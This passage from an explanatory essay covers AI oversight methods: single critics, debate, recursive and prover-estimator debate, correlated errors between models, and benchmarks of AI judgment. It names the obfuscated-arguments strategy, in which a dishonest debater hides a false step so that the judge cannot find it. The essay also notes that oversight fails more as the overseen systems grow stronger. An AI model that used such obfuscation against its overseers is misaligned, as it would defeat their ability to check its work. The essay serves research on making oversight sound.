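Suppose the relief agency gives the four-road plan to a second model, the critic, and asks for the plan's worst flaws. The critic lists three: the drivers will work longer than the rules allow, the fuel estimate leaves out idling engines, and one flood could close all four roads because they cross the same flood plain. An official checks the roster and finds that the first complaint is wrong. The second is right but trivial. The official confirms the third in a minute with a map, and accounting for it lowers the plan's estimated chance of success from 99.8 percent to 89.9 percent, below the agency's target of 95 percent.

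The official didn't have to trust the critic, because each complaint included something specific the official could look up. A vague complaint that the plan was "too optimistic about access" would have been no more useful than telling Power that his numbers were off.

Now suppose the model that wrote the plan disputes the third complaint. In a debate, both models argue before the official. The planner's model says that engineers raised the north road after the last flood, so it would stay open. The critic replies that they raised the road but not the approach to its bridge. The argument has now come down to the height of one approach, which the official can have somebody measure. If the planner's model is right, the north road still has its usual 0.8 chance of being open during a flood, and the plan meets the aim after all:

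0.9 × 0.998 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.978

A longer plan needs a third method, recursive debate, which splits the argument into parts. The first debater breaks the claim that the plan will work into smaller claims: each road has a 0.8 chance of being open, one road can carry enough food, the roads close independently, and there are enough trucks. The second debater picks the claim it thinks is false, here that the roads close independently. The first debater splits that claim into the claims that no two roads share a bridge, a tunnel or a river. The second debater disputes the claim about the river, and the official judging the debate checks it on the map. If each claim splits into ten, after three rounds the judge has to check only one of 1,000 small claims.

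### What the experiments found

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Early experiments compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Power's briefing in Omaha resembled a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. When both consultant and judge were people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

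In the two best-known studies of 2024, Khan and colleagues found gains from debate when the debaters had evidence the judge could not see, while Kenton and colleagues found weak gains or none when the judge could see everything (as recounted in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). Some of the early benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting hidden evidence. Such quotations could still help an overseer who lacks the time to read a plan, or the clearance to read all of it, provided somebody checks them.

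Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. A stronger model proposed an answer. The same model, acting separately as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a consultancy that had no critic. Their score averages how well the judge recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

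| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 and 28.8 percent | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 and 12.5 percent | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 and 65.2 percent | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 and 59.0 percent | None clearly measurable |
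| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 and 52.0 percent | None |

A wide gap in general ability did not guarantee a gain. The last pair had a gap of 13 points and gained nothing, while the larger Qwen pair had a gap of less than nine and gained a lot. According to Elasky and colleagues, critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what they wrote. In the two failures, judges checked much less once a critic joined in, and summarized its disagreement as if it were testimony. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an official who forwards a critic's list without opening the map is making the same mistake as those judges.

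The successes came mostly from judges accepting wrong answers less often. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers hardly changed. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. For problems like these, an agency could save money by buying one good critique and skipping the debate.

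Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with model judges. All of them used ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The title gives the overall finding, but results varied among the model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 percent, which removed more than a third of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26 to 78.95 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. An overseer shouldn't assume that debate will at worst leave a judge's accuracy unchanged.

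A judge who easily gets lost in an argument might do better if the two models try to resolve their disagreement together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better than with a debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse, probably because they could learn from the conflict. Cooperation is also risky for war plans, because two models that share a mistaken assumption will have no disagreement to resolve.

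None of these methods removes the difficulty of overseeing a much stronger system. In 2025 Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games, including debate and a war game. They report that oversight worked best in debate for a given gap in skill, but failed more often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

The gains from critics in the table also come from tasks with checkable answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. Nobody can run a war plan to see whether it was right. Parts of a plan can be checked, such as the height of a bridge approach or the number of weapons within 50 miles of Moscow, and the experiments support using critics on those parts. They provide much less evidence about whether a critic can tell an official how much destruction is enough.

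### When a flaw exists but nobody can find it

Recursive debate works only if the second debater can tell which part of the argument is false. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that only one is false and neither debater can work out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

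A computer can quickly show that a 600-digit number made by multiplying two huge primes is not prime, without finding either factor. A debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. An opponent who guesses will usually pick a true claim and lose the debate, despite being right that the number is not prime.

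Rathjens was in a similar position after he looked up what SIOP-62 would do to a city like Hiroshima. The plan assigned it four large weapons, which suggested that something was wrong, but he couldn't tell from this whether the fault lay in the damage criteria, the reliability estimates or the assurance goal. The planners could have defended each number separately.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but the second, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks one part and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. An estimator that can work out that one part in 100 is false, but not which one, can give each part a probability of 99 percent. If the prover can't identify the false part either, it can't show that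 any estimate is wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer wins the debate. In a simplified case, if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, that is one in 10,000.

The paper proves that an honest debater can win using about as much computing as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the parts do not change the conclusion. The four-road plan is fairly stable. If each road's chance of being open is 0.79 instead of 0.80, the formula still gives 99.8 percent. But a plan with 100 independent steps that must all succeed is much less stable. It has a 37 percent chance of working if each step has a 99 percent chance, and a 90 percent chance if each step has a 99.9 percent chance. Because a difference of less than one percentage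 point per step decides whether this plan will probably work, the proof does not cover it. An overseer can reasonably object to such a plan for that reason alone, and ask for one with fewer steps that must all succeed.

The judge must also be able to settle the smallest claims correctly. The proof concerns the best strategies in a game, so it does not show that training will produce debaters who follow them. The proof is a reason to build and test such systems, but people can't yet rely on it to certify a plan.

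### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model helps only when it notices something the planner missed. Suppose the planner misses a certain kind of flaw 20 percent of the time and so does the critic. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is:

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

A correlation of 0.25 doubles the figure to 8 percent. A correlation of 0.75 raises it to 16 percent, which is hardly better than using the planner alone.

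The lower of those correlations is close to a measured one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of two models. The study also tested probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3 percent of false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1 percent when judged by probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28. The researchers warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing, as a critic of a plan would.

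Forecasts look worse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 questions, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. That range comes from other research with other questions, so the comparison is rough, and a surprising event will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even so, the practical effect is large. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasters is worth about as much as having 1.2 independent ones:

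3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

An official who asked all three models about the chance of a flood, and was reassured by their agreement, would have learned little more than from asking one. At a correlation of 0.2, the same three would be worth 2.1 independent models.

Buying the critic from another company helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they had the same developer or the same underlying design. It also found that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. A critic must be capable enough to find faults the judge would miss, but the most capable critics are also the most likely to share the planner's errors.

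A critic can still be useful when it shares the planner's errors. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was the same model as the one that proposed the answer, and it helped in three pairs out of five. Checking an answer is a different task from producing one, and a model can catch its own mistake when it checks. It is much less likely to notice something that was missing from its training or its briefing. For example, if neither model has a map of the flood plain, they may debate a plan at length without mentioning the river.

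### Judging proposals that have no answer key

The test most like reviewing a strategic plan may be *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

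The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice of proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other experienced researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance, and the other models' scores could not be distinguished from chance. Fable 5 reached 60 percent only at its highest reasoning effort and scored 48 percent at its lowest effort.

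Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, the model got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to, which likely explains the low score. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. A critic that makes this mistake might have rated SIOP-63 highly because the plan obeyed every clause of its guidance.

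Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A reviewer who asks a model to compare two plans should therefore ask twice, once in each order, and ignore any preference that reverses.

The human judgments used as the standard were also inconsistent. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other 53 percent of the time, so the 77 percent applies only to pairs on which somebody had a firm opinion. The discussions showed why they disagreed. In 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 23 percent they expected different results from a technique, and in 21 percent they weighted things like importance and novelty differently. Rereading settles the first kind of disagreement and an experiment might settle the second, but the third is a matter of policy, as it was when the planners in Omaha decided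 what a steel town was worth compared with a bomber base.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance, because the people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model could not search the web. The ten-minute figure is right, since people spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes discussing 15 proposals. A review like Miller's would give both people and models much more time and might improve the judgments of both.

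Doing well on other tasks did not predict good judgment here. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. A model could score low on 92 pairs because of bad luck, or because it has consistent preferences that differ from the experts'.

Models do far better when they can try things and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the compute and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, so the contrast isn't exact, but it suggests that reviewers should turn as many questions as they can into ones with measurable results. For example, they could replace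 "Is this plan excessive?", a question like those in TASTE, with "How many weapons can the planner remove before the damage to any target falls below the required level?", which a program can answer.

### Which method to use, and how to test the critic

It makes sense to start with a single critic, because it takes few resources and one critique gave most of the benefit in the experiments. The reviewer should ask the critic for specific faults and where to check each one. A debate is worth adding when the planner disputes a fault and the answer depends on a fact the judge could look up, or when the debaters can see evidence that the judge can't. If the two sides disagree about how much risk to accept, a debate can set out the options, but someone with authority has to choose between them.

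A separately built model, like the Navy's simulation of SIOP-62, takes the most resources. It is useful when the whole result looks wrong but nobody can find the faulty step, because it can produce a different total without locating the error. A language model from another company is a poor substitute for a program built from different data and methods. A hydrologist's river model, for example, would make the flood calculation more independent.

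Reviewers can test an AI critic before relying on it by planting errors in plans. They take 40 plans they believe to be sound and put one serious error into 20 of them, such as counting the same risk twice, treating linked failures as independent or leaving out a major effect. They then give the critic all 40 without saying which ones they changed. Suppose it finds 16 of the planted errors and raises a serious false alarm on six of the sound plans. Its detection rate is 80 percent, though with only 20 planted errors the true rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent.

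The critic's false alarms matter as much as its detections. Suppose the agency then reviews 200 real plans, 50 of which have a serious flaw. At those rates, the critic will flag 40 of the flawed plans and miss the other 10. It will also flag 45 of the sound plans, so more than half of its warnings will be false. If officials start ignoring the critic because of these false alarms, its 80 percent detection rate will help them little.

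Reviewers should attempt the same 40 plans themselves, first alone and then with the critic's help. This shows whether the critic is better than they are and whether they check its claims, the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. People should choose the flaws to plant, preferably from real failures, because a model that invents them may leave out the kinds it can't detect. Arithmetic slips are easy to plant and find, so a critic that catches all of them may still miss an omission as large as leaving the fires out of SIOP-62.

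Two critics can also give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. If one finds 12 real flaws, the other finds ten and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four are left. This assumes that the critics search independently. If they tend to notice the same flaws, the estimate will be too low. With eight shared flaws instead of six, for example, it drops to 15, of which they have found 14, so only one seems to be left. Reviewers can test for this by counting how many of the planted flaws both critics missed.
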